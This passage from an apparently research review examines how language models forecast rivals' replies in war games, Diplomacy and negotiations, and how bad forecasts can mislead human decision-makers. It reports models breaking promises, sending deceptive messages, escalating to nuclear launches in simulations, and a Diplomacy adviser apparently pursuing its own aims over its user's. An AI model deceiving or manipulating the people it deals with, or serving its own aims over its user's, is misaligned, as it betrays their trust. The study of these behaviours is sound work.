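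This kind of game is still worth using despite these problems. It can show how reputations form and how an agent responds to a broken promise, which a single decision can't. Asking for the forecast before the action also prevents a model from inventing a prediction to justify a choice it has already made. Models can play far more games than people can, which makes controlled experiments practical. Payne accepts, however, that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all the findings. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which models' decisions changed when the same crisis prompt was run again, so any single game could easily have turned out differently.

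Newer tests confirm that small changes to the setup affect escalation. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the 2024 experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model. Asking it to think privately about ways to de-escalate before acting reduced the average escalation score from 6.37 to 2.76. Asking it to pursue its goals while avoiding unwanted reactions from adversaries reduced the score to 4.61. They did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so a lower score does not necessarily mean better strategy.

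Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, removed the possibility of retaliation. Nine models each advised a nuclear power in the last round of a game against an opponent with no nuclear weapons. Touchent told the models that their leaders expected to win and that a launch would bring immediate victory, then ran each condition 30 times to measure how often a model launched.

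GPT-5.2 launched nuclear weapons in every English run, even when its side was already certain to win. It was much more restrained in the open-ended crisis games, as we would expect if the prospect of retaliation had held it back there. But Touchent's prompt didn't only remove retaliation. It also presented the crisis as a board game, asked for a single decision and made winning the goal, so the removal of retaliation may not be the cause. The result still shows that GPT-5.2 has no general aversion to launching nuclear weapons in simulations.

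The language a model reasons in can also change its decision. With its side already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs when an English prompt told it to reason in English, and in 37% when the same prompt told it to reason in Japanese. Both conditions had the same opponent and payoffs, and neither involved retaliation, so a better forecast of the opponent can't explain the difference. When reasoning in Japanese, Claude wrote more about the moral cost of a launch, which the prompt had not mentioned.

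## Games with more than two players

In the simulated nuclear crises, each model had only one opponent to forecast and one set of bluffs to read. A third player makes forecasting harder because a move against one rival also changes what the others expect. Suppose Italy attacks Austria in a seven-player war game. Turkey may join to get a share of the territory. Russia may defend Austria because it doesn't want a stronger Italy nearby. France, Italy's ally, may notice that Italy has left its western border undefended and break the alliance.

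The number of possible joint replies grows quickly with the number of rivals. If each rival has ten plausible sets of orders, two rivals have 100 joint replies and six have one million. Against six rivals, an agent comparing ten moves of its own would have ten million cases to consider. Even if it predicted each rival correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, it would predict all six correctly only 26% of the time.

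An agent doesn't have to examine every case, because many distant rivals hardly affect it. But accurate forecasts for each rival are not enough if the rivals coordinate. Suppose an agent can hold off one attacker but not two, and each of its two neighbours has a 30% chance of attacking. Both attack 9% of the time if they decide independently, but 30% of the time if they have agreed to act together. The five-player ring game avoided this difficulty because players could assume that both neighbours would choose the same number.

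### How Cicero predicted six rivals

Much of the research on this problem uses Diplomacy, a board game in which seven European powers compete for 34 supply centres. The more centres a player holds, the more armies and fleets it can keep, and a player with 18 centres wins. Each turn, the players negotiate in private, without binding agreements, then write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit can hold, move, or support another unit, including another player's. An attack succeeds only if it has more support than the defence, so players usually need allies to advance.

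*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, a Meta program that combined a small language model with a separate planning system. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program can learn an unbeatable strategy by playing against itself, but this is not guaranteed when players can cooperate. An earlier self-play program was superhuman in two-player Diplomacy but did badly in games with several people, because it had not learned how people expect an ally to behave. Cicero therefore needed a model of human players.

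It started with a model trained to imitate people, which estimated what each player would do given the board and the conversation so far. Cicero then adjusted these estimates for self-interest. It assumed that a player chooses action a with probability proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ),

where τ(a) is the imitation model's probability, Q(a) is the action's expected value to that player, and λ sets how closely the player sticks to typical human behaviour. As an invented example, suppose a rival has promised peace, so the imitation model gives an attack a probability of 20%, but attacking is worth 1 point more to the rival than keeping the promise. With λ = 1, the predicted probability of an attack rises to 40%, and with λ = 0.5 it rises to 65%. Cicero could therefore expect a betrayal without judging whether the promise was a lie.

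Cicero made a separate prediction for each rival, using only its own conversation with that rival, because players can't react to messages they haven't seen. To allow for agreements made in conversations it couldn't see, it sampled 1,000 combinations of orders from these predictions. It gave more weight to combinations that were more likely under coordinated play than under independent play. It then chose the orders with the highest expected value against this sample, with a slight preference for orders that matched what it had said.

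Before sending a message, Cicero also recalculated its forecast of what every player would do after the message was read, and it dropped messages that would lower its own expected value. But these forecasts covered only the current turn. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero did not model how a message might affect its relationships over the rest of the game.

In 40 anonymous online games against 82 people, Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. These results are strong evidence that its planning worked against people, but weaker evidence that it could influence them. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran about two dozen further games for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* and concluded that Cicero won through strategy and remained limited at deception and persuasion.

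### Moving the search into training

*DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) drops negotiation and replaces Cicero's planning during play with a fine-tuned language model. The model chooses orders for one unit at a time, taking into account the orders it has already given. With ten units and about 26 possible orders each, it makes ten choices among about 26 options instead of one choice among 26¹⁰, or about 140 trillion.

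DipLLM's training data came from games played by DipNet, an older program that imitates human players. A search method related to Cicero's estimated how good each set of orders was, given the other players' likely orders, and DipLLM learned to favour the better ones. It therefore learned orders that suited predictions about its rivals, but it makes no explicit predictions during play. Xu and colleagues say DipLLM needed only 1.5% as much data as Cicero, though they estimated the amount of Cicero's data from the computing power Cicero used.

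The researchers tested DipLLM in Diplomacy games without messages, where one agent faced six copies of another. A player's score was the square of its number of supply centres divided by the sum of the squares for all seven players, so equal players would average 14.3%. DipLLM averaged 23.0% across a group of opponents, and Cicero without its search averaged 20.8%. Against six copies of Cicero with search, DipLLM still won more than one game in seven.

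Fine-tuning raised the score of the version that chose orders unit by unit from 9.9% to 29.4% against six copies of DipNet. These results show that a language model can learn to play well against several rivals, but they don't show that it can predict their moves or negotiate with them.

### Current models' forecasts in Diplomacy

In October 2026, Ni, Liu and colleagues tested such forecasts directly in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*. They gave models positions from human games without negotiation and asked them to predict the next board. OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol predicted the whole board correctly in 40.5% of cases when the prompt included every player's orders, but in only 7.5% when it included one player's orders.

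Predicting a whole board is a strict test because one wrong unit makes the whole answer wrong. The researchers therefore also asked the models to predict the other players' orders and counted how many were right. The last column covers units whose orders involved the same provinces as another player's unit.

| Method | All units | Interacting units |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 16.8% | 10.9% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 20.7% | 16.5% |
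| Each unit's most frequent order in past games | 22.6% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on 20,000 examples | 30.7% | 26.6% |
| DipNet | 45.9% | 43.0% |

GPT-6-Sol did no better than a rule that ignores the current position. DipNet's score shows that the players were much more predictable than GPT-6-Sol's result suggests. However, both GPT-6 models ran at low reasoning effort, and DipNet had learned from far more human games. A stronger model with more time to reason could do better.

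In a separate set of games with negotiation, giving GPT-6-Sol one player's messages raised its accuracy in predicting the other players' orders by only about one percentage point, partly because 44% of these cases contained no messages.

Ni and colleagues also changed the agent's orders and asked for a new prediction. Because players write their orders in secret, this change can't affect what the rivals do in the same turn. An agent should therefore keep its forecast of their current orders fixed and let only their later replies vary. When the change made no difference to the real board, the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B still predicted a different board 59.6% of the time. This fell to 29.4% when the prompt included the rivals' orders, so about half of the false changes apparently came from wrong or inconsistent guesses about those orders.

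Such errors make plans look better than they are. In games against DipNet, a fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B predicted the results of up to ten candidate moves, and the agent played the one with the best predicted result. As the number of candidates grew, the predicted gain rose but the actual gain did not. More candidates did help when the model had the rivals' orders.

### What broken promises reveal

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, August 2025) presents software that lets any general language model play the full game of Diplomacy without special training. The software describes the board in text, listing each unit's neighbours, the nearest enemies and supply centres, and the legal orders. It also gives each model its private diary and a label for each relationship, from enemy to ally. The models exchange messages and then submit orders. If a model gives no valid order for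 a unit after a second attempt, the unit holds its position.

The researchers tracked the promises that four models made while playing France in eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o identified the promises, and another checked whether France's next orders matched them. The table shows the share of promises that each model broke.

| Model | To support a unit | To join an attack | Not to attack | Not to interfere |
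|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.8% | 59.8% | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3 | 74.4% | 62.3% | 34.1% | 25.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 71.8% | 61.6% | 49.3% | 29.9% |
| Mistral Small | 76.0% | 78.1% | 28.7% | 23.2% |

Models broke 60–78% of their promises to support a unit or join an attack. Duffy and colleagues infer that the models have an "emergent understanding of strategic cost", keeping promises that are easy to keep and breaking those that would most limit their freedom.

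A simpler explanation is that some promises require more competent play. A model can keep a promise not to attack by doing nothing, and with the basic prompt Mistral Small ordered its units to hold 58.9% of the time. To keep a promise of support, a model has to write a specific valid order. The game rejected 6–14% of the models' orders, and support orders were often invalid. Since the second judge also counted a failure to act as a broken promise, some of these betrayals were probably mistakes. Agreement on the judgments was also only moderate in a check of 50 messages (Cohen's kappa of 0.5).

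An agent may betray another player deliberately without considering how the victim will respond. An agent with foresight would weigh the immediate gain against the expected retaliation and the loss of other players' trust. Suppose an agent would gain two supply centres by betraying a player who has a 50% chance of taking two back, for an expected gain of one centre. If two allies would also withdraw help worth 0.75 centres each, the agent would lose half a centre on average. It would therefore choose the betrayal if it considered only the victim's response, but not if it also considered the allies'.

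The promise data can't distinguish these agents, because the data cover only the next set of orders and include no forecasts. The models broke promises to their immediate neighbours more often. This might suggest disregard for retaliation, since neighbours can retaliate most easily, but neighbours also have the territory most worth taking. The software can replay a single turn up to 120 times, so researchers could vary whether the victim can strike back and see whether the betrayal rate changes. They could also ask the model beforehand what each player would do if the model kept its promise and if it broke it.

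Newer models also break promises, and deception can help them win. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a four-player conquest game with private negotiations and secret objectives. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6% of its games, about the same as people in the same starting positions (41.5%). It kept 77.7% of its agreements, compared with 65.4% for people, but sent deceptive messages in 31.2% of its negotiations.

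When the researchers told agents drawn from six models, including GPT-5.2, to deceive when necessary, the share of negotiations with deception rose from 21.1% to 83.0%, and the agents' win rate rose from 22.2% to 32.7%. Their opponents' responses did not cancel the benefit. This is weak evidence about how third parties react, though, because players could see only the actions that they took or that targeted them, so a third player would often not have known about a betrayal.

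In one game, a player called Yellow hid its objective, allied with both Blue and Green, and then persuaded Blue to attack Green. It later pretended to forgive a betrayal by Blue, used Blue's support, and then betrayed Blue to win. This is better evidence of planning than a broken promise alone, because Yellow used one rival's likely reaction against another. But it is a single example that the researchers selected.

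*Agent Island* (2026) describes a game in which seven models talk privately and vote to eliminate one player in each of the first five rounds. The eliminated players then vote on which of the two remaining players wins. A model that betrays an ally to survive a round may therefore need that ally's vote at the end.

### How negotiation and more players affect results

Adding players does not make every model perform worse. *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. OpenAI's o1 averaged 16.4 out of 25 with two players and 14.2 with five. DeepSeek R1 scored 6.0 with two players, 16.0 with three and 13.0 with five.

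As the number of players in Diplomacy rose from two to five, the models gave less accurate orders and gained fewer supply centres. The loss of accuracy suggests that the game became harder for them. The fall in centres is weaker evidence of this, because more players were competing for the same territory.

Negotiation had mixed effects in the four-player version. With messages allowed, o1 finished with 10 supply centres instead of 17, while GPT-4o rose from 15 to 17 and DeepSeek R1 stayed at 16. Yao and colleagues suggest that social interaction disrupted o1's planning, but a higher share of its moves and attacks succeeded when it could negotiate, which doesn't fit that explanation well. o1 also sent about nine peaceful messages for every hostile one, the highest ratio of the six models, so it may instead have become less willing to take territory.

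Another OpenAI model, o3, showed a similar pattern in the games run by Duffy and colleagues. It beat Kimi K2 by 3.1 points without messages but by only 0.65 with them, and the researchers suggest that good relationships made it reluctant to attack its allies. An agent may do worse by overvaluing an alliance, as well as by ignoring how an ally will respond to betrayal.

In *Cooperate to Compete*, by contrast, agents that could not negotiate won only 12.3% of their games, compared with 22.2% normally. Unlike in the earlier comparison, their rivals could still make deals with one another. An agent may therefore gain little when everyone can negotiate but do much worse when it is the only one that cannot.

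Players' negotiation tactics are also related to how well they do. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label eight tactics in human games, such as discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. All eight were associated with gaining supply centres in the same year. Discussing moves had the strongest correlation, at 0.24, compared with 0.18 for sharing information about a third player's moves. These correlations are modest and don't show that the tactics caused the gains, since players in a strong position may have more to discuss.

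The researchers then had three small models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, write replies in 1,000 human negotiations. The 24-billion-parameter Magistral came closest to the human mix of tactics. A version of Llama trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning was furthest from it, especially in how it discussed moves and shared information about third players. Fine-tuning on messages from successful human players brought all three models closer to the human mix. Li and colleagues did not test whether the fine-tuning helped the models win, and a model can imitate a persuasive message without predicting how the other players will respond.

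## Prompting, search and training that make agents consider replies

Language models often fail to anticipate replies unprompted, so researchers have tried to build prediction into how they make decisions. Some prompt the model to simulate its rivals before it acts. Others add a separate opponent model or a search through moves and replies, or train the model by having it play against chosen opponents. These methods usually improve results in the games tested, but many of the tests used opponents that closely resembled the simulated or modelled ones. Some of the methods also do not predict how an opponent's reply would depend on the agent's move.

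### Simulating how the opponent reasons

The simplest prompt asks for a prediction before a move, which helped GPT-4 alternate with its partner in the Battle of the Sexes. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *K-Level Reasoning*, went further and simulated each rival in a fresh session of the same model. Their program takes the current situation, every player's public history and a depth K, and returns one move:

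- At depth 1, it shows the model a player's history and asks for that player's move.
- At depth 2, it first obtains a depth-1 move for each rival, then gives the model these predictions and asks for the agent's own move.
- At depth 3, each simulated rival predicts everyone else's depth-1 move before choosing.

A depth-1 player does not anticipate the other players' moves, so depth 1 corresponds to level 0 in level-k reasoning and depth 2 to level 1. The number of model calls rises quickly with depth because every player has to simulate all the others. With five players, one decision takes 5 calls at depth 2, 21 at depth 3 and 85 at depth 4.

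The main tests used GPT-4 at depth 2. In a version of the beauty contest, five players aimed for 80% of the average. In an auction, five residents bid for each day's water and lost health when they went without. In a negotiation, two players divided items they valued differently. The table compares the method with answering directly and with using a single prompt to get a prediction before the answer.

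| Method | Guessing rounds won | Auction days survived, out of 10 | Negotiations won | Tokens per guessing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 16% | 6.5 | 39% | 14,900 |
| Prediction first | 40% | 6.2 | 54% | 32,100 |
| K-Level Reasoning | 65% | 9.0 | 59% | 124,900 |

Simulation clearly helped in the guessing game and the auction. In a benchmark of social conversations, the improvement with GPT-4o was not statistically significant.

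The rivals in the guessing game and the auction also ran on GPT-4, which probably made the method look more effective than it would be against other opponents. A fresh session of GPT-4 is a good stand-in for another copy of GPT-4, but it may be a poor one for a person or a different model. The simulated rival is given the real rival's past moves, but the model has to fill the gaps with its own knowledge and habits. A model that would never make a reckless move may therefore fail to predict one. Payne's crisis games offer a possible example. GPT-5.2 was restrained in most of the open-ended games and also predicted too much restraint from its opponents, though Payne did not test whether it was basing those predictions on its own behavior.

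Zhang, Mao and colleagues also used scripted opponents, which do not reason like GPT-4. When these programs repeated the previous round's target number, K-Level Reasoning won 75% of rounds and the next best method won 27%. When the programs varied that number slightly at random, K-Level Reasoning won 18%, about the same as three simpler methods.

Models do not always assume that a rival thinks as they do. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) had 28 models play the beauty contest against opponents described as humans or as AI models. Twenty-one changed their guesses depending on the description, with a median guess of 20 against humans and 0 against other AI models. The other seven, mostly older or smaller models, showed no clear or consistent difference. Labeling the opponent in the prompt can therefore correct some of a model's tendency to assume that others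 think as it does, but only if the opponent behaves as the label suggests.

Greater depth did not always help. Against GPT-4 answering directly, agents using depth 3 won 77% of guessing rounds, while agents using depth 2 won 82%. Against opponents using depth 2, agents using depth 3 won 60%, compared with 52% for agents using depth 2.

K-Level Reasoning predicts what rivals will do in the current round, not how they would later respond to each move the agent might make. In ten games of the prisoner's dilemma, two depth-1 players always cooperated and two depth-3 players always defected. Defecting is correct in a single round, but an agent facing a grim-trigger rival, which never cooperates again after a defection, also needs to predict the rounds that follow.

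### Writing down a model of one opponent

Structured Opponent Modeling keeps its assumptions about a rival in a graph that researchers can inspect. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SOM*, build it from the agent's observations and the opponent's moves:

1. The graph begins with an arrow from each thing the agent can observe, such as last round's average, to the opponent's next move.
2. After each move, the model writes an explanation of it. Another prompt turns the explanation into a chain, such as last round's average → the opponent's estimate of this round's average → the opponent's choice.
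3. The program merges equivalent steps, counts how often each recurs and keeps the two most frequent.
4. To predict the next move, the model works through the graph in order, using examples of earlier reasoning that led to correct predictions. The agent then chooses its own move.

With GPT-4o, this method won 53% of rounds in the same guessing game, compared with 45% for K-Level Reasoning and 8% for GPT-4o alone. Against a mixed group of opponents, it won 64%, compared with 42% for K-Level Reasoning. In the water auction, the agent survived 7.8 days on average instead of 7.1. It also won more often than the other methods in a word game where players try to identify the one player with a different word.

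Better forecasts may explain only part of the gain. In one comparison, adding the middle steps to the graph raised the win rate from 19% to 51% but reduced the average prediction error only from 30.4% to 27.1%. Building the graph during play took about 97,000 tokens per guessing game, nearly four times as many as K-Level Reasoning used. Playing with a finished graph took 36,000.

These opponents used different prompts but the same underlying model, GPT-4o, so the results are weak evidence of performance against unfamiliar models or people. Cao and colleagues also gave a finished graph and its examples to Llama 3 8B, whose win rate rose from 7% to 31%. A weaker model can therefore use the information, but Llama faced the same kind of opponent that the graph described.

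The agent could insert each of its possible moves into the graph and predict how the opponent would respond. As published, the method instead makes one prediction from past observations and then chooses a move. Cao and colleagues also caution that they inferred the graph's arrows from observation and did not verify that they represent causes. A rival that raises its bids on a fixed schedule could look like one that raises them in response to the agent.

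### Searching through moves and replies

Look-ahead search makes conditional forecasts directly. The program tries each of its own moves, finds the opponent's best reply, and chooses the move that leaves it best off after that reply. To do this, it needs a list of legal moves, rules that determine the result of each move, and a way to score the resulting position.

Suppose a chess player's queen, worth 9 points, can take either a knight worth 3 or a pawn worth 1. A second enemy pawn guards the knight, and nothing guards the first pawn.

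| Agent's move | Immediate gain | Opponent's best reply | Loss from the reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the knight | 3 | Pawn takes queen | 9 | −6 |
| Take the pawn | 1 | No capture available | 0 | 1 |
| Retreat | 0 | No capture available | 0 | 0 |

A myopic agent takes the knight. An agent that searches one reply ahead takes the pawn, because it chooses the move a with the highest value of

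u(a) − max L(a, r),

where u(a) is the immediate gain and L(a, r) is the loss if the opponent answers with r. The maximum covers every reply the opponent could make.

This calculation assumes that the opponent will find its best reply. If the agent instead believes that the opponent will take the queen with probability p, taking the knight is worth 3 − 9p on average, which is better than 1 only when p is below 2/9, or about 22%. A search can use a model of the opponent in this way, but a small error in the model can reverse the decision.

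Looking one reply ahead can also mislead. If the opponent's capture of the agent's queen allowed the agent to deliver checkmate, losing the queen would be worthwhile, but a search that stopped at the capture would miss this. Searching further ahead quickly requires much more computation. With 35 legal moves in each position, there are 1,225 combinations of a move and a reply, and about 1.5 million once each side moves again.

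Language models can imagine sequences of moves and replies in their written reasoning, but not reliably. In a six-card version of poker, *SAGE* found that over 47% of a model's planning steps relied on assumptions it later reversed, such as a guess about the opponent's hand. The model's estimate of how likely the opponent was to make a particular move could also vary from 10% to 90% in the same situation.

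*SAGE* moves most of the calculation outside the language model. Before play, an algorithm plays the game against itself many times until its strategy is close to an equilibrium. At each decision, the prompt gives that strategy's move probabilities and an estimate of the opponent's style, such as cautious or aggressive. It may also include possibilities that the model could have overlooked in similar past positions. The model then follows this strategy or departs from it to exploit the opponent.

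The table shows average payoffs per game for DeepSeek V4 Flash with its built-in reasoning turned off, against six styles of opponent.

| Game | Model alone | Equilibrium strategy alone | SAGE | Tokens per game, model alone / SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-card poker | 0.78 | 0.91 | 1.14 | 1,800 / 4,600 |
| Liar's Dice | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 3,300 / 10,800 |
| Goofspiel, a bidding game | 1.44 | 1.08 | 2.74 | 2,900 / 15,900 |

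SAGE used more tokens than the model alone, but far fewer than other elaborate methods, one of which needed about 646,000 per game of Goofspiel. It was designed to recognise these same six styles, and its results were more mixed against ten other agents that it had not been designed around. It at least broke even against eight of them in Liar's Dice, eight in Goofspiel and only five in poker. In poker, it lost about 3 chips per game to the same language model with only the equilibrium guidance. An agent that departs from equilibrium to exploit one opponent can become exploitable by another.

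In one poker hand, SAGE held a queen, with which the equilibrium strategy bets 84% of the time. It checked instead because it predicted that an aggressive opponent would respond to a check by betting, and it won 14 chips. This is a selected example, and SAGE gave the most aggressive style a probability of only 24.5%.

SAGE's gains in poker depended heavily on the accuracy of the calculated equilibrium strategy. When that strategy was much less accurate, SAGE's average payoff fell from 1.14 to 0.83, barely above the 0.78 the model earned alone.

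### Why negotiations and crises are harder to search

The rules of a board game define every possible reply and its result. In a game like chess, the agent also knows what the opponent wants, because one side's gain is the other's loss. A negotiator can say anything, make a new offer or walk away, and its costs and alternatives are usually private. In a crisis, a government may also change its goals or do something nobody had listed. *AI Arms and Influence* gave both sides in its nuclear crises the same 30 options and a territorial score, which real leaders do not have, and this made the crises searchable in principle. *IFPV* (2026), which describes a system for planning and checking military operations, notes that rule-based war simulations struggle with open-ended tactics and intelligent opponents for a similar reason.

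Even when an agent can't search every possible move and reply, it can search a sample of them. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model propose five strategies and a message for each. A second model read the record of earlier negotiations and played the opponent. The program simulated the rest of the negotiation after each message, then sent the message with the best simulated result. The agent therefore had a forecast of what would follow each message it considered.

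They tested the method in repeated negotiations over a sale and an exchange of resources. It raised the average reward for Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 in all 12 combinations of model and role. Turning on ordinary reasoning lowered the reward in four of the eight combinations tested. The method's advantage over unmodified models also held against opponents that used other techniques for adapting between negotiations.

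When both negotiators ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Liu and colleagues simulated the opponent with the smaller Flash-Lite to avoid what they call "self-modeling bias", in which an agent could predict its opponent unusually well because both are the same model. The tests of K-Level Reasoning did not include this safeguard.

Errors in the simulated opponent add up over a conversation. Liu and colleagues prove that, on a reward scale from 0 to 1, the error in a plan's estimated value is at most the sum of the simulator's errors at each of the opponent's turns. If the simulator's probabilities are wrong by up to 5 percentage points at each of five turns, the estimate can be off by up to 0.25. The estimated difference in value between two plans can be off by twice that if their errors go in opposite directions.

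Sampling can also miss the reply that matters most. If a hostile reply has a 10% probability, five simulations of the same message will all miss it 59% of the time, even with a perfect simulator. Liu and colleagues also instruct the simulated opponent to favour the agent when the likely reply is uncertain. This encourages the agent to try promising offers, and in a repeated sale the agent can learn from a refusal. In a nuclear crisis, the same optimism could lead the agent to discount a catastrophic reply, with no later round to correct the mistake.

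### Training through play

Training can make good replies more likely without a long simulation before every move. Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, introduced a method called SCO-PAL, which they applied to Qwen2-7B in six games, including Connect Four, Nim and Liar's Dice:

1. The model plays 1,000 matches of each game against a chosen opponent.
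2. The program scores every move by the share of matches that the player went on to win after making it in the same position.
3. The model learns to imitate moves that score above 0.5. A further round of training makes those moves more likely and the others less likely.

The researchers compared practice opponents ranging from random players to programs that search hundreds of possible continuations. The best was a copy of the model itself (self-play). Against the strongest search program, the model won only about 5% of its practice matches, so it had few successful moves to learn from. The table shows how self-play changed the model's average win rate, with ties counting as half a win.

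| Test opponent | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 52.4% | 70.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.1% | 64.8% |
| GPT-4 | 28.4% | 54.8% |
| Strong search program | 5.8% | 10.6% |

None of these opponents took part in the self-play training, so the gains carried over to unfamiliar players. But the 10.6% average against the search program overstates the result, because most of it comes from a simple form of poker, in which luck plays a large part. The trained model never won in Connect Four or Nim.

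The scoring method helps explain why. Suppose a reckless move wins 60% of practice matches because the opponent, a copy of the model, usually overlooks the right reply. The move scores 0.6, so training makes it more common, although an opponent that finds the reply would win every time. Training against other rivals has the same weakness, as seen in Xie and colleagues' hide-and-seek model and in Tran and Yu's pricing agents. Fine-tuning on opponents' move probabilities also carried over poorly to prompts that didn't describe the opponent.

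More self-play does not reliably improve results. SCO-PAL's results improved at first when the researchers repeated the process, but fell slightly in the third round. Each experiment also required eight high-end graphics processors. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues that a model that trains through self-play without human language is unlikely to keep its own language natural, which is a drawback for agents that have to talk to people.

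Zhang, Rong and colleagues also tested the trained model on three new games, but only against random players. Its average win rate rose from 65% to 73%, mostly because its win rate in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 37% to 60%. A player who always defects never scores less than its rival in that game, so the model could have improved without foreseeing retaliation.

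## How errors about an opponent lead to bad advice

An agent that plays Diplomacy or sets prices acts on its own forecasts. In decision support, a model proposes options, compares them or forecasts their results, and a person chooses. That person could catch a bad forecast of the opponent's reply before it does harm, but only if they can see the forecast and they check it.

### From a wrong forecast to a harmful decision

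As an invented example, suppose a government asks a model whether to press a rival for a concession. Pressing gains 10 if the rival yields and loses 40 if it retaliates, and holding back is worth 0. If p is the probability of retaliation, pressing is worth on average

10(1 − p) − 40p = 10 − 50p,

which is positive only when p is below 20%. A model that estimates p at 10% values pressing at +5 and recommends it. If p is really 50%, the expected result is −15.

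The cost of an error depends on more than its size.

| Model's estimate of p | True p | Recommendation | Expected result | Loss compared with the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | Press | −15 | 15 |
| 50% | 10% | Hold back | 0 | 5 |
| 50% | 90% | Hold back | 0 | 0 |
| 18% | 22% | Press | −1 | 1 |

The first three estimates are each off by 40 percentage points, but acting on one loses 15 and acting on another loses nothing. A model's average forecasting error is therefore a poor guide to the quality of its advice.

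A forecast that names only the most likely reply can be correct and still mislead. If the chance of retaliation is 40%, the rival will probably yield, but a planner who treats yielding as certain values pressing at 10 when its expected value is −10. Whenever the chance of retaliation is between 20% and 50%, this error makes pressing look worthwhile even though its expected value is negative. The forecasts in Payne's crisis games named only the most likely reply.

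The model must estimate p, the probability of retaliation, more precisely when the possible loss is larger. If the loss from retaliation is 1,000 instead of 40, pressing is worthwhile only when p is below about 1%. The model would then have to distinguish a risk of 0.5% from a risk of 2%, and checking whether it could do so would take hundreds of similar crises.

The person who receives the advice may see none of these numbers. A sentence such as "a firm demand now should bring a quick settlement" contains a forecast, but it omits the probability and what happens if the rival refuses. Practising against a simulated opponent may not reveal that the forecast is wrong either. *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (2025) describes Trucey, a coach that predicts how a user's boss will react under pressure and bases both its advice and its practice conversations on that prediction.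 If the prediction is wrong, the simulated boss will be wrong in the same way, so the advice will seem to work.

Finally, the person accepts the recommendation. Psychologists call excessive reliance on automated advice automation bias. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises research in which people were especially likely not to check such advice when they had a lot else to think about, and adds that a model's fluent explanations make its advice seem more credible. A record of accuracy can make the problem worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reviews research that found more of these errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If a model has been right about a rival through months of routine bargaining, people might therefore check its advice least just when a crisis changes the rival's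 incentives.

### How often people follow strategic advice

People in strategic games do not always follow a model's recommendations. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play bargaining games in groups of three. The players traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each of them, and nobody knew the others' values. In each game, they could use one form of help from Gemini 2.5 Flash. An Advisor proposed a move, a Coach commented on the player's own plan, and a Delegate acted without asking for approval.

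Groups without AI achieved 0.537 of the largest possible gain. The last column shows how access to each form of help changed that figure.

| Form of help | Share of offers made with it | Change in the group's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 54.9% | +0.006 |
| Coach | 43.4% | +0.026 |
| Delegate | 48.5% | +0.084 |

Players who asked the Advisor for an offer sent it unchanged 70.6% of the time, so roughly four in ten of all offers in those games came entirely from the model. The Coach had less influence. Only 30.5% of users changed their offer after its comments, and users deciding whether to accept someone else's offer kept their first decision 96% of the time.

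Ignoring the model was usually a mistake in this game. Accepted trades that began with the Advisor's help produced an average joint gain of 3.20, compared with 2.68 for trades that people proposed themselves. Only the Delegate seemed to help groups overall, and that result was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. If the advice had rested on a bad forecast, ignoring it would have protected people. But Zhu and colleagues did not include deliberately bad advice, so they could not test whether people can tell when to override it. Players also had only 60 seconds per turn, and the model took about 11 seconds to answer.

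Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, turned Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy program, into an adviser for 41 human players over twelve games. Novices accepted 32.6% of its suggested moves and veterans 6.4%. These rates probably understate its influence, because the program made new suggestions after every message a player sent. Players also borrowed parts of the messages it proposed.

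The advice helped novices compete with veterans, but the players who relied on it most were also the least able to spot its mistakes. When a player wanted an alliance, for example, the program sometimes recommended moves that the prospective ally would have seen as hostile. Gu and colleagues suspect that it was pursuing Cicero's own aims rather than the player's. A novice who followed such advice could have lost the ally without understanding why.

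People may also trust an adviser without being influenced by it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants rated AI advisers as more rational and trustworthy than human ones, but neither kind of adviser changed their donation decisions. However, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that effect even when the advice was wrong and participants earned money for correct answers. Neither study involved an opponent.

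Training may help people rely on advice more sensibly. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify a military target, then showed them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answer. The cadets were less likely than members of the public to trust the algorithm too much or reject it too readily. But recognising a target is easier to practise than predicting a rival government, because trainees can find out the right answer.

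### Experts and models in a US–China crisis

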